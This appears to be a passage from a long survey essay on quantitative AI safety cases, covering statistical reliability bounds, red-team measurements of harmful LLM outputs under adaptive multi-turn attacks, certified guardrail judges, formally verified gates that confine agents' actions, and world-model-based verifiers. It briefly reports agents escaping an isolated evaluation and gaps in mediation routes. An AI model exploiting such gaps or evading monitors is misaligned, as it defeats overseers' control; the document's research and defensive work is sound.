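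The trials also have to use the same unit as the claim. Clymer and colleagues' example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe covers a whole deployment period, so supporting it at the 95% level would take 3,000 clean deployments, not 3,000 clean answers. Supporting Buhl and colleagues' example of 10⁻⁷ per year would take 30 million clean years.

### The 1993 arguments

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the software fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and test budgets rarely allowed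 more than ten copies.

One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the decline in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years to find.

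Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the bugs left after each fix cause failures less often and are harder to find. In one command and control system, the total running time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the estimate. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

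A fix can also introduce a new bug of any severity, so a clean record from before the fix is weak evidence about the fixed program. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no available method could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software, even if engineers combined several kinds of evidence. They don't think a target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

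Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Language models partly fit this description, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and three million short answers are affordable. Deciding which of those answers are failures is harder. Butler and Finelli had already pointed out that checking an output can take longer than producing it.

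### What prior knowledge can add

Conservative Bayesian inference can avoid part of the problem. Engineers seldom start from complete ignorance, since they know how they built the system and what they have proved about it. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, an expert has to give a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more than an expert can honestly supply. In the conservative version, the expert makes only one or two judgements, and the analysis assumes the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that certainty about reliability is rarely possible and that expert judgement will therefore remain part of the case.

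Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a million uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that it always fails, so before any testing the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as 1%. Passing 3,000 trials rules out that case. The worst remaining assumption is that, if the expert is wrong, the system fails about once in 3,000 uses. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in the trials, and a much lower one would add less to the chance of failure. Even on this assumption, the chance that the next use fails is about 2.2 in a million.

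The Clopper-Pearson limit from the same 3,000 trials is 1,000 in a million. That is a limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, while 2.2 in a million is the chance of failure on the next use. Most of the gap, though, comes from the expert's judgment. If the expert is only 50% sure, the chance of failure rises from 2.2 to 94 in a million. Even unlimited testing without a failure can't bring it below one in a million, because the expert claimed only that the failure rate was no higher than that.

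Engineers might be able to justify 99% for a small emergency shutdown program, but for a frontier model they would have to justify it mostly with other tests of the same model.

### Limits on what a language model will answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each one at random according to probabilities it computes. The same prompt can therefore get 1,000 harmless answers and then a harmful one, so even a single prompt has a failure rate.

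Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of a bomb. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three chemical names. Random sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 5.2%. (They use two-sided intervals, which put the limit after n clean trials at about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.)

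They then used the same budget to search for harmful answers directly. The probability of any particular answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the summed probabilities of the different harmful answers found give a lower bound on the true rate. A pattern in the model's internal activations guides the search. If the pattern is misleading, the search finds less, but the bound is still valid. They found that the true rate was at least 4 in 10 million.

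The certain bound is therefore a lower bound on harm. If a billion people sent this prompt, at least 400 would get a harmful answer on average. A safety case needs an upper bound, and the evidence for one is still the 5.2% from sampling, which is about 100,000 times higher than the lower bound.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use a form of branch and bound to find guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that an answer passes a check. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished answer and checks each finished one. Suppose answers with a combined probability of 0.55 have passed, answers with 0.20 have failed, and the remaining 0.25 is unresolved. The true probability of passing is then between 0.55 and 0.80. The researchers call a prompt safe if the lower limit reaches 0.9 and risky if the upper limit is below 0.9.

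They tried to provoke five open-weight models into toxic language, using 300 prompts that included hostile instructions. For Qwen3-4B, the program proved 142 prompts safe and 54 risky and left 104 undecided. For Llama-3.3-70B, it proved one safe and 279 risky. Nazeri and colleagues' method, run with the same budget, proved fewer prompts risky and none safe.

These limits are still far from what a safety case would need. A "safe" prompt may produce a toxic answer one time in ten, and the answers were at most 32 tokens long. Proving a failure rate below 0.1% would require leaving less than 0.1% of the probability unresolved, but the average for Qwen3-4B was 22%.

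Wadhwa and colleagues also combine both kinds of bound. They drew 300 prompts at random from a large pool of attacks on privacy, computed limits that hold with certainty for each prompt, and used the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the share of risky prompts in the whole pool. With 95% confidence, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the pool gets the model to reveal a real e-mail address more than one time in ten. In a separate test, two reasoning models drafted code before giving their final answer. Among the drafts that passed a security check, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to a final answer that the program proved risky, so passing the check is poor evidence that the final answer is safe.

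### Conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply Clopper-Pearson to whole conversations. They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime and generated 100 related but milder questions for each. They used four random rules to string the questions into conversations. Under one rule, the questions move towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. They ran 50 conversations for each goal under each rule, and GPT-4o judged whether any answer was catastrophic.

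In the median cybercrime case with random questions, Amazon's Nova Premier had no failures, and the 95% interval for its failure rate was 0 to 7.1%. For DeepSeek-R1, the interval was 72% to 94%. The sample is large enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe in these conversations, but not to show that Nova Premier was safe. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure for each goal and rule, or about a million for each model.

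The rule for choosing questions matters as much as the sample size. Claude Sonnet 4's interval for cybercrime was 3% to 21% with random questions and 20% to 47% with the rule that adapts to refusals. Real attackers can also adapt, and if one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, they can hold 1,000 conversations.

### Guardrails and judges

Developers often use a second model, called a guardrail or judge, to check the first one's answers. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) has the guardrail score each statement as the model writes it. If a statement is scored as too risky, the model goes back and tries again. The paper then uses a set of calibration prompts to put an upper limit on the risk.

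This is an upper limit on risk, as a safety case needs, but "risk" here means the guardrail's score. An attack that the guardrail fails to detect would therefore leave the measured risk low. Kang and colleagues also state their theorem as if it limited the risk of each answer, but the inequalities in their proof limit only the average risk.

Every method of this kind is more likely to pass an overly risky setting by luck when it tests many settings. Suppose a developer separately tests 20 settings whose risks are all slightly above the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Kang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the settings, which makes each test stricter. With a risk target of 10%, the measured risk of every setting they tested stayed below the target.

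Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound how often the judge itself is wrong. Normally the tester needs fresh examples for this, because a model does better on the examples it trained on. PAC-Bayes bounds allow the developer to reuse the training examples in exchange for a penalty that grows with the complexity of what the model learned. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, but a simple relative of it shows the idea:

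true error ≤ training error + √((bits × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

Here "bits" is the length of the computer file that describes the change from the original model, and n is the number of examples. The penalty allows for the chance that some change that fits in a file of that length looks good by luck. For an 80-bit file, the penalty is 1 percentage point with 300,000 examples and 19 points with 792. For an 800,000-bit file, the penalty with 300,000 examples is 96 points, so the bound is nearly vacuous.

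Lamb and colleagues therefore restrict fine-tuning to very small changes. On their largest dataset, they certified error rates of at most 17% to 23% for five guardrail models. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way had error rates 2 to 7 percentage points lower, but their certified limit was 100%. Developers therefore have to choose between a more accurate model and one with a useful limit. The limit also applies to the error rate over safe and dangerous answers combined, so all the errors could be dangerous answers that the model passes as safe.

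### What must stay the same

Each of these results is a statement about one particular set-up:

| Work | What it bounds | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer to one prompt, from below | Model, prompt, definition of harm, sampling settings, maximum length |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Chance that an answer to one prompt passes a check, from both sides | Weights, prompt, check, sampling at temperature 1 (the model's unaltered probabilities), maximum length |
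| Wang and colleagues | Chance that a random conversation turns catastrophic, from both sides | Model, pool of questions, rule for combining them, judge |
| Kang and colleagues | Average risk as the guardrail scores it, from above | Model, guardrail, settings, source of prompts |
| Lamb and colleagues | Judge's error rate, from above | Judge, the model it checks, that model's settings and system prompt, source of prompts |

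A developer can freeze the models and the settings, but must then repeat the work after every update. Lamb and colleagues would recompute their certificate even for a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The source of prompts is harder to freeze, because users decide what to type.

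## Guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs

A bound on the software around a model needs no assumption about the prompts or the model, unlike a bound from samples. A language model only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions, such as paying a bill or reading a file, and engineers can prove what that software will and won't do.

Moon and Varshney build a safety guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when the operators lose active control. The rods drop whatever caused the failure, so nobody has to predict it.

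### A model that could request anything

An agentic framework is the software that connects a model to its tools. In Moon and Varshney's set-up, the framework accepts a fixed list of request types, such as "read this file" or "call this tool". They call each such request a typed action.

The proof represents the AI as a procedure whose code is left unspecified. The verifier, a program that checks proofs, is given only the type of value the procedure returns, so it must allow for every value of that type at every step. The proof therefore holds whether the model is careful, faulty or trying to cause harm, and it also covers later models if the interface stays the same.

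The useful bound is on the effects of the model's outputs, and the software has to provide all of it, because allowing any output places no limit on the model itself.

### A payment limit

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works through the case of an agent that pays merchants from a fixed budget. The software keeps a ledger of the money it has reserved, starting at zero. When the model requests a payment, the software refuses if the payment would bring the reserved total above the budget. Otherwise it enters the amount in the ledger and then asks a payment provider for, say, a single-use virtual card limited to that amount.

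With a budget of 100, four requests might go like this:

| Payment requested | Already reserved | Sum | Decision | Reserved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | Pay | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 110 | Refuse | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | Pay | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 | Refuse | 100 |

The proof covers every other sequence too. The reserved total starts at 0, which is within the budget. If it is within the budget before a request, it stays within the budget afterwards, because a refusal leaves it unchanged and the software approves a payment only if the new total is at most 100. The range from 0 to 100 is an invariant set, like the range from 0 to 0.75 for the tank. The proof holds whatever the model's reason for requesting a payment, even if a malicious web page told it to.

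This limits what the ledger records, but the account holder cares about what merchants charge. To limit those charges too, the provider must guarantee that the charges on each card, including fees and retries, never exceed the card's limit, and that nobody can charge the account without a card. The total charged is then at most the total reserved, which is at most 100.

The software has to reserve money before it issues a card. If it counted money only when receipts arrived, it could issue two cards for 60 each before the first receipt, and merchants could charge 120. The amount to reserve also depends on the provider's exact terms. If the provider lets merchants exceed a card's limit by 10%, the software has to reserve 66 for a payment of 60.

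The bound can also be loose, because the ledger never lowers an entry. If a hotel charges only 45 on a card issued for 60, the agent can't spend the other 15.

### From the specification to the program

A real payment program also has to handle identifiers, retries and error messages, which would clutter the proof. Moon and Varshney therefore divide the work. They first prove the policy for a specification, a simplified machine that contains only what the policy needs. In the payment example, it could be a single number, the reserved total. They then prove that the program refines the specification, which means that it never does anything the specification doesn't allow. This requires three things:

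1. The program's starting state matches the specification's. An empty ledger matches a total of zero.
2. Every step the program can take matches a step that the specification can take in response to the same request. Adding a ledger entry of 40 matches raising the total by 40.
3. Whenever the specification's step complies with the policy, so does the program's matching step.

The theorem is that if the specification complies with the policy for every sequence of requests, and the program refines the specification, then the program also complies for every sequence. By the first two conditions, every run of the program has a matching run of the specification, step by step, with the same requests. The specification's run complies because all its runs do, so by the third condition the program's run complies too.

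If a programmer has the software issue the card before it writes the ledger entry, there is briefly a new card but no new reservation. The specification has no such step, so the second condition fails and the verifier rejects the proof.

The method is older than AI agents. Moon and Varshney follow *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015), which used refinement to verify distributed systems (programs that run across several computers).

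### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent as a graph of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The interface has only four types of action, and the policy has three rules:

- The agent may read files only inside its workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
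- It may take only a fixed number of steps.

Moon and Varshney verified two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny checked each path through an agent's graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then compiled the verified code to Python. They believe this is the first verification of its kind for an agentic framework, although *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), published a few months earlier, makes a similar claim for its own agent software.

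AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, which makes such work cheaper, but the specifications might be poor. A specification that merely redescribes the program is easy to satisfy and useless. To prevent this, the AI that wrote the safety property normally had no access to the program's code. Each result also had to pass three checks, two of which tested that a deliberately weakened or faulty version of the proof would fail.

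All three checks missed a serious problem in one specification for the document agent. Dafny accepted the proof, but the proof put no limit on which documents the agent could read. The template for the specifications had a list of tool calls but no list of documents. This happened in a comparison run where the AI filling in the template could look at the code and left the list of tool calls empty. The claim "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no listed calls to check. When the AI couldn't look at the code, it entered document reads as tool calls, so the claim covered them. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that the lists in each safety claim can contain something.

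### What remains to be trusted

The proof removes the model from the list of things to trust, but the list still includes:

- the policy itself
- the definitions that link the specification, the program and real effects
- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- the code that turns the model's text into a typed action
- the Python installation, operating system and hardware underneath

*Agenra* (2026), an agent permission system with a verified core, has a similar list, which also includes the judgment of human reviewers. The core checks that a reviewer approved an action, but not whether the approval was right.

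Experience with verified software shows that these items matter. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems, including IronFleet, and found 16 bugs caused by violations of assumptions on which the verified parts relied. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

### Does every effect pass through the interface?

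The most important assumption is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity, and security engineers call it complete mediation. In the payment example, the assumption fails if the agent can use the bank account directly. The proof that the ledger shows at most 100 would still be valid, but the agent could spend more.

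Ciliberto and colleagues prove that when an agent can act only through approved requests, engineers can study each tool with no agent running and apply the results to every agent. Without this isolation, the analysis must also cover whatever else the agent might do, which again requires predicting its behavior.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for agents' actions. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee depends on every effect reaching the gate, and that engineering, not proof, ensures this. In the strictest version of the gate, the operating system lets the agent's tools connect only to the gate.

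Even counting the routes is hard. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a similar gate into an operating system, first reported that the gate covered all 123 routes from agents to the system. A later count found 59 routes, of which the gate covered 43. The author withdrew the original claim and disclosed six routes that still needed a gate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation reached outside systems.

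Moon and Varshney argue that their assumption, effect exclusivity, is still better than the alternatives. Training a model to behave well, or monitoring its reasoning, depends on facts about the model that become harder to check as models improve. Effect exclusivity is a fact about ordinary software, which engineers can audit and repair, and a more capable model doesn't make it false. That is true, but if engineers have overlooked a gap, a more capable model is more likely to find it, so the evidence that there are no gaps has to get stronger as models improve.

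### The price of forbidding more

Each action that the designer removes from the interface makes the guarantee stronger but rules out every task that needs it. If the payment software also capped each payment at 30, the agent could never book the hotel for 60. An interface that permits nothing is perfectly safe but useless. At the other extreme, if an interface included a tool that runs any command on the computer, a proof that the agent uses only approved tools would guarantee very little, because that one tool can do almost anything.

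*The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested how safety checks affect agents doing simulated customer service for airlines and shops. The checks stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. They recovered from a blocked action at most about a fifth of the time. The experiments used two small open models, so stronger ones may do better.

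These guarantees can make agents less useful, partly because they require some decisions to be made too early. Whether a payment is legitimate can depend on who asked for it and why, and software can often establish this only roughly. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor that can only allow or refuse an action must therefore either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The paper proposes holding doubtful actions and deciding later. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies a design that makes the model write its plan before it receives any data from its tools, so that the data can't change the plan. The researchers had to document the format of every tool's output in advance to keep the agents reasonably useful.

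Ciliberto and colleagues try to avoid forbidding more than necessary. A designer who writes fixed rules has to anticipate every situation, and usually forbids some safe actions as a precaution. In their system, the parties state only the conditions that must always hold, such as one on the total budget. The agent may request any action, but must attach a proof that the conditions will still hold, and a small program checks the proof before the agent can act. If the agent can't find a proof, it can't take the action, even if the action is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues have proved that the system enforces its conditions, but haven't yet tested how much useful work an agent can do under it.

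Designers can also reserve formal proof for the few skills with a high impact, such as making payments. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) predicts that proof will be worth the effort for these, and that testing will be enough for most of an agent's skills.

### Harm through permitted actions

A proof of this kind can only use terms defined in the interface, such as the type of action, its arguments and the state of the program. These terms can easily express "the agent e-mails only existing customers" but not "the agent's e-mails are truthful", because truth depends on what the words mean and on facts outside the program.

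David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, make this limit precise. They prove that a monitor can keep an agent's recorded actions within a contract of permitted targets, actions and budgets, whatever the model does. The monitor allows or blocks each action based on a description that omits the content of messages. If two messages have the same description and everything before them looked the same to the monitor, it has to treat them alike. It therefore can't block a false message and allow a true one to the same customer, and can rule out lies only by blocking both.

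The designer can add a judge that reads the messages, but this brings back a component that is sometimes wrong. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel contract permits only hotels that an agreed source, which can be an AI model, rates at least 7. The proof guarantees that the hotel has the rating, not that the family will like it. *BEAVER*'s limits on a model's text could complement a proof about the model's actions, but Moon and Varshney leave combining them to future work.

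A contract can also omit a requirement that everybody took for granted. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. The agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists translating requirements into formal terms as an unsolved problem.

Even a complete contract about actions covers nothing beyond the interface, so it can't rule out harm that depends on what the reader of a permitted message does next.

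## Predicting consequences with a model of the world

Limiting what an AI system does does not by itself limit the consequences. Capping the inflow at 0.15 keeps the tank from overflowing only if the equation for the tank, which is a small world model, is right.

Whether a chatbot's advice harms somebody can also depend on many facts about that person and their circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, when the concern is usually how outcomes relate to inputs.

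Even the starting definition of harm requires a world model. An action causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI prescribes a drug, the patient's health ends up at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the default is 0.7. The prescription caused harm if another drug would have brought the patient's health to 0.8, but not if every option would have led to 0.4. Nobody can observe what the other drug would have done, so a model has to estimate it.

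A model of the world an AI acts in can also be simpler than the AI, so describing that world may be easier than understanding the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that the rules of chess are less complex than a program that plays chess well.

### Model, specification and verifier

Their framework, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model answers questions about what would happen if the AI produced a given output.
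- The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a quantitative guarantee.

In the version with the strictest separation, nothing the AI produces reaches the world until the verifier approves it, so the AI itself can remain a black box.

A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. A specification ψ assigns a number from 0 to 1, such as the chance of an overflow within a day, to each pair of a policy π (the AI's way of choosing actions) and a model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), often as a range, and the system passes if the whole range is permissible. If the permissible range is 0 to 0.001, a result of 0 to 0.0004 passes, but 0 to 0.02 fails, even if the true value is 0.0001.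 Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally set the permissible risk through collective deliberation.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. At Levels 6 and 7, the verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, but at any moment it gives only an estimate. A Level 8 verifier also calculates how much it has not covered, and a Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. The researchers think strong guarantees require at least Level 8.

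All of this holds only relative to the world model. A correct proof about an inaccurate simulator bounds what happens in the simulator, but its conclusion is only a prediction about the real world.

### From no model to every possible world

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column applies the distinction between predicting and bounding to their levels.

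| Level | World model | Predicts or bounds? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Neither |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Predicts |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which testers compare with models that scientists already accept | Predicts, with a spread of theories |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Predicts, from assumptions that people can read |
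| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Bounds |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | Bounds |

The proof that the payment ledger never exceeds 100 is close to Level 5 because it holds whatever merchants do. The claim about what merchants actually charge depends on the card provider's terms, which are a small world model, so that claim is not close to Level 5.

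At Level 4, "sound abstraction" means that the simplified model includes every step the real system can take. The tank's level can be classed as low (up to 0.5), middle (above 0.5 and up to 0.75) or high (above 0.75). With an inflow between 0 and 0.15, a low level is at most 0.55 a minute later, and a middle level is between 0.4 and 0.75. The abstraction therefore needs only two rules: low leads to low or middle, and middle leads to low or middle. These rules prove that a tank that starts low never gets high, though they don't give its exact level. The model would be unsound if an engineer left out the step from low to middle because it never appeared in the logs.

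This is the refinement condition from the payment software, applied to nature instead of a program. A programmer can read the program, but for nature we have only the laws of physics, and even a perfect physical theory would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research goal and describes them as still challenging to construct.

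Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because an engineer also wrote the cruise controller's equations by hand, and those equations fix the leading car's braking command at a value that real drivers exceed.

For very complex environments, such as the economy, a machine would have to learn or write the model. Learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. The ideal remedy is to keep every theory that fits the data and weight each by its probability, but the exact calculation is usually too large to carry out. Approximations predict better with more computing power, but they still don't provide bounds.

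Engineers can model some parts of a system more strictly than others. They might model a sensor strictly and the people around it loosely, by listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety under all of them. The range of 0 to 0.15 for the tank's unknown inflow is a simple example of such a set.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models of anything outside software. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that even with the rules, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

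Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that a model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. "The temperature stays below 50" can be true and useful even if no one knows the exact temperature. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she would check whether any pairing of a protein in the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, because an over-approximation usually excludes some acceptable cases.

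Hatfield-Dodds had already criticized proposals of this kind in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that they require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The calculations would need quantum chemistry, and biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Ammann's method is sound only if the list of proteins is complete and the model of their interactions includes every route into the cell. If either condition fails, the method produces a prediction rather than a bound.

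Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, commented under Ammann's essay that the proposal was more modest. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably refuse all others. This is much easier to prove because it bounds the machine's outputs, but the board still has to judge which sequences could cause disease.

Ammann says the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. She concedes that it is a poor fit where the result depends on what particular individuals do, and she doesn't think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe. Another commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and so far nobody has an answer.

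Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the framework since 2024. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme originally focused on controlling physical systems and then widened to a general mathematical toolkit. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) makes cybersecurity the initial focus and leaves richer physical systems for later. The stated reason for the change is the speed of AI progress, not any failure to build world models, though software is the one area where the thing to be modelled comes with an exact description.

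### A small error over a thousand steps

Dalrymple and colleagues' first reply to the charge of complexity is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Here is the result for a model that is wrong one time in 1,000:

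| Steps | Probability that the proof still applies |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The 36.8% is a lower bound rather than a prediction, because many errors in a model do no harm, but a safety case can rely only on that bound. Raising it to 99.9% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million.

The formula also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step whenever the model has been right so far. If ε is only an average over many runs, each run could have its one error at a different step. The floor is then 1 − nε, which is zero after 1,000 steps.

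Someone also has to supply a value for ε. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most one in a million takes about three million sampled steps without an error, and those steps have to resemble the ones the AI's actions will bring about.

The value of ε also depends on what counts as wrong. If the true level is 0.501, a point prediction of 0.5 is wrong, and almost all point predictions will miss in this way, while a model that gives a range is wrong only when the true level falls outside it. Widening the range lowers ε but makes the specification harder to prove. The formula is therefore most useful with a model that already gives bounds.

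Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a short stretch at a time. The floor for 100 stretches of ten steps is still 36.8%, but it rises if a monitor detects an error in the model and a backup takes over before any harm occurs. If that happens for 99% of errors, the effective error rate drops to one in 100,000 and the floor becomes 99.0%.

Ammann describes a design of this kind with two controllers, one advanced and one simple. The verifier has to show only that, over the next couple of steps, the system stays in states from which the simple controller could still rescue it, not that the advanced controller is safe forever. One commenter objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee is about the model, so the monitor is needed to compare the model with the world.

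### Does a dangerous AI need a predictable world?

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, then it is possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent guaranteed to perform close to the best possible on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also proves that this model can be recovered from the way the agent acts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are partly hidden or random.

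This is not enough to support the reply. An AI can succeed with a model of only the few paths it intends to use, and it can choose predictable ones, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path that could lead to harm. The AI can also act, observe the result and adjust, which takes less foresight than proving in advance that nothing will go wrong. Its world model would also be a Level 1 black box inside a system that nobody trusts yet.

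The argument also doesn't cover accidents. An AI that recommends the wrong dose can kill a patient without planning anything. So a dangerous planner shows at most that good predictions are possible along the paths it plans, not that anyone can bound everything that might happen.

Finally, they reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because outsiders can challenge a written assumption. But strategies differ greatly in how much they assume. The payment limit relies on working software and a few of the provider's terms, whereas a proof that a chatbot never harms anyone would rely on a model of everyone it talks to.

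### World models that robots learn

In robotics, a world model is usually a neural network trained on recordings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers several things, including models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators.

Nobody has a usable equation for sweets falling out of an open bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore built a safety filter that learns from camera images, in four parts:

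1. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state. In one experiment the list has 544 entries.
2. A latent dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
3. A failure classifier scores each latent state, with negative scores for failures such as a spill. It learns from images that people or a simulator have labelled as safe or failed.
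4. The filter learns the Hamilton-Jacobi value, with the classifier's score as the safety margin.

Computing the value on a grid over 544 variables is infeasible, so the filter learns it approximately, by trial and error. The dynamics model simulates the trials, so the robot can practise avoiding spills without causing any more. Each trial starts from a real recorded image, and the model generates what follows. In one experiment the researchers stopped after 25 simulated steps, before the predictions could drift too far from the data.

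While the robot is working, the dynamics model predicts the latent state each proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is not above a small threshold, the filter substitutes the action it rates as safest.

### What the filter prevented

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle, because the exact answer is known for that problem. The filter learned from 2,000 random drives, and its only inputs were images and the car's heading. They compared it with a filter trained on the car's true position and equations of motion.

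The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for the other filter. The car then started from 250 states in which an exact controller can always avoid the obstacle. It avoided the obstacle from 240 of them with the image-based filter and from 246 with the other. The image-based result is impressive for a system that works from pictures, but it still includes ten avoidable collisions in a very simple world with plenty of data.

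The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Across 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share of attempts in which a red block was knocked over from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A competing filter reduced the share to 22% at its stricter setting, but the arm completed only 8% of attempts safely. In one recorded failure, the first filter identified the situation as hopeless at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they were down at step 28.

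For the third test, a real robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. Without the filter, a deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a good controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

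These results show that the filter helps, but they support only a weak bound. With four spills in 15 runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the spill rate is 51%, and it applies only to that bag, that table and that controller. The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills with M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar but that the dynamics model had never learned how they move.

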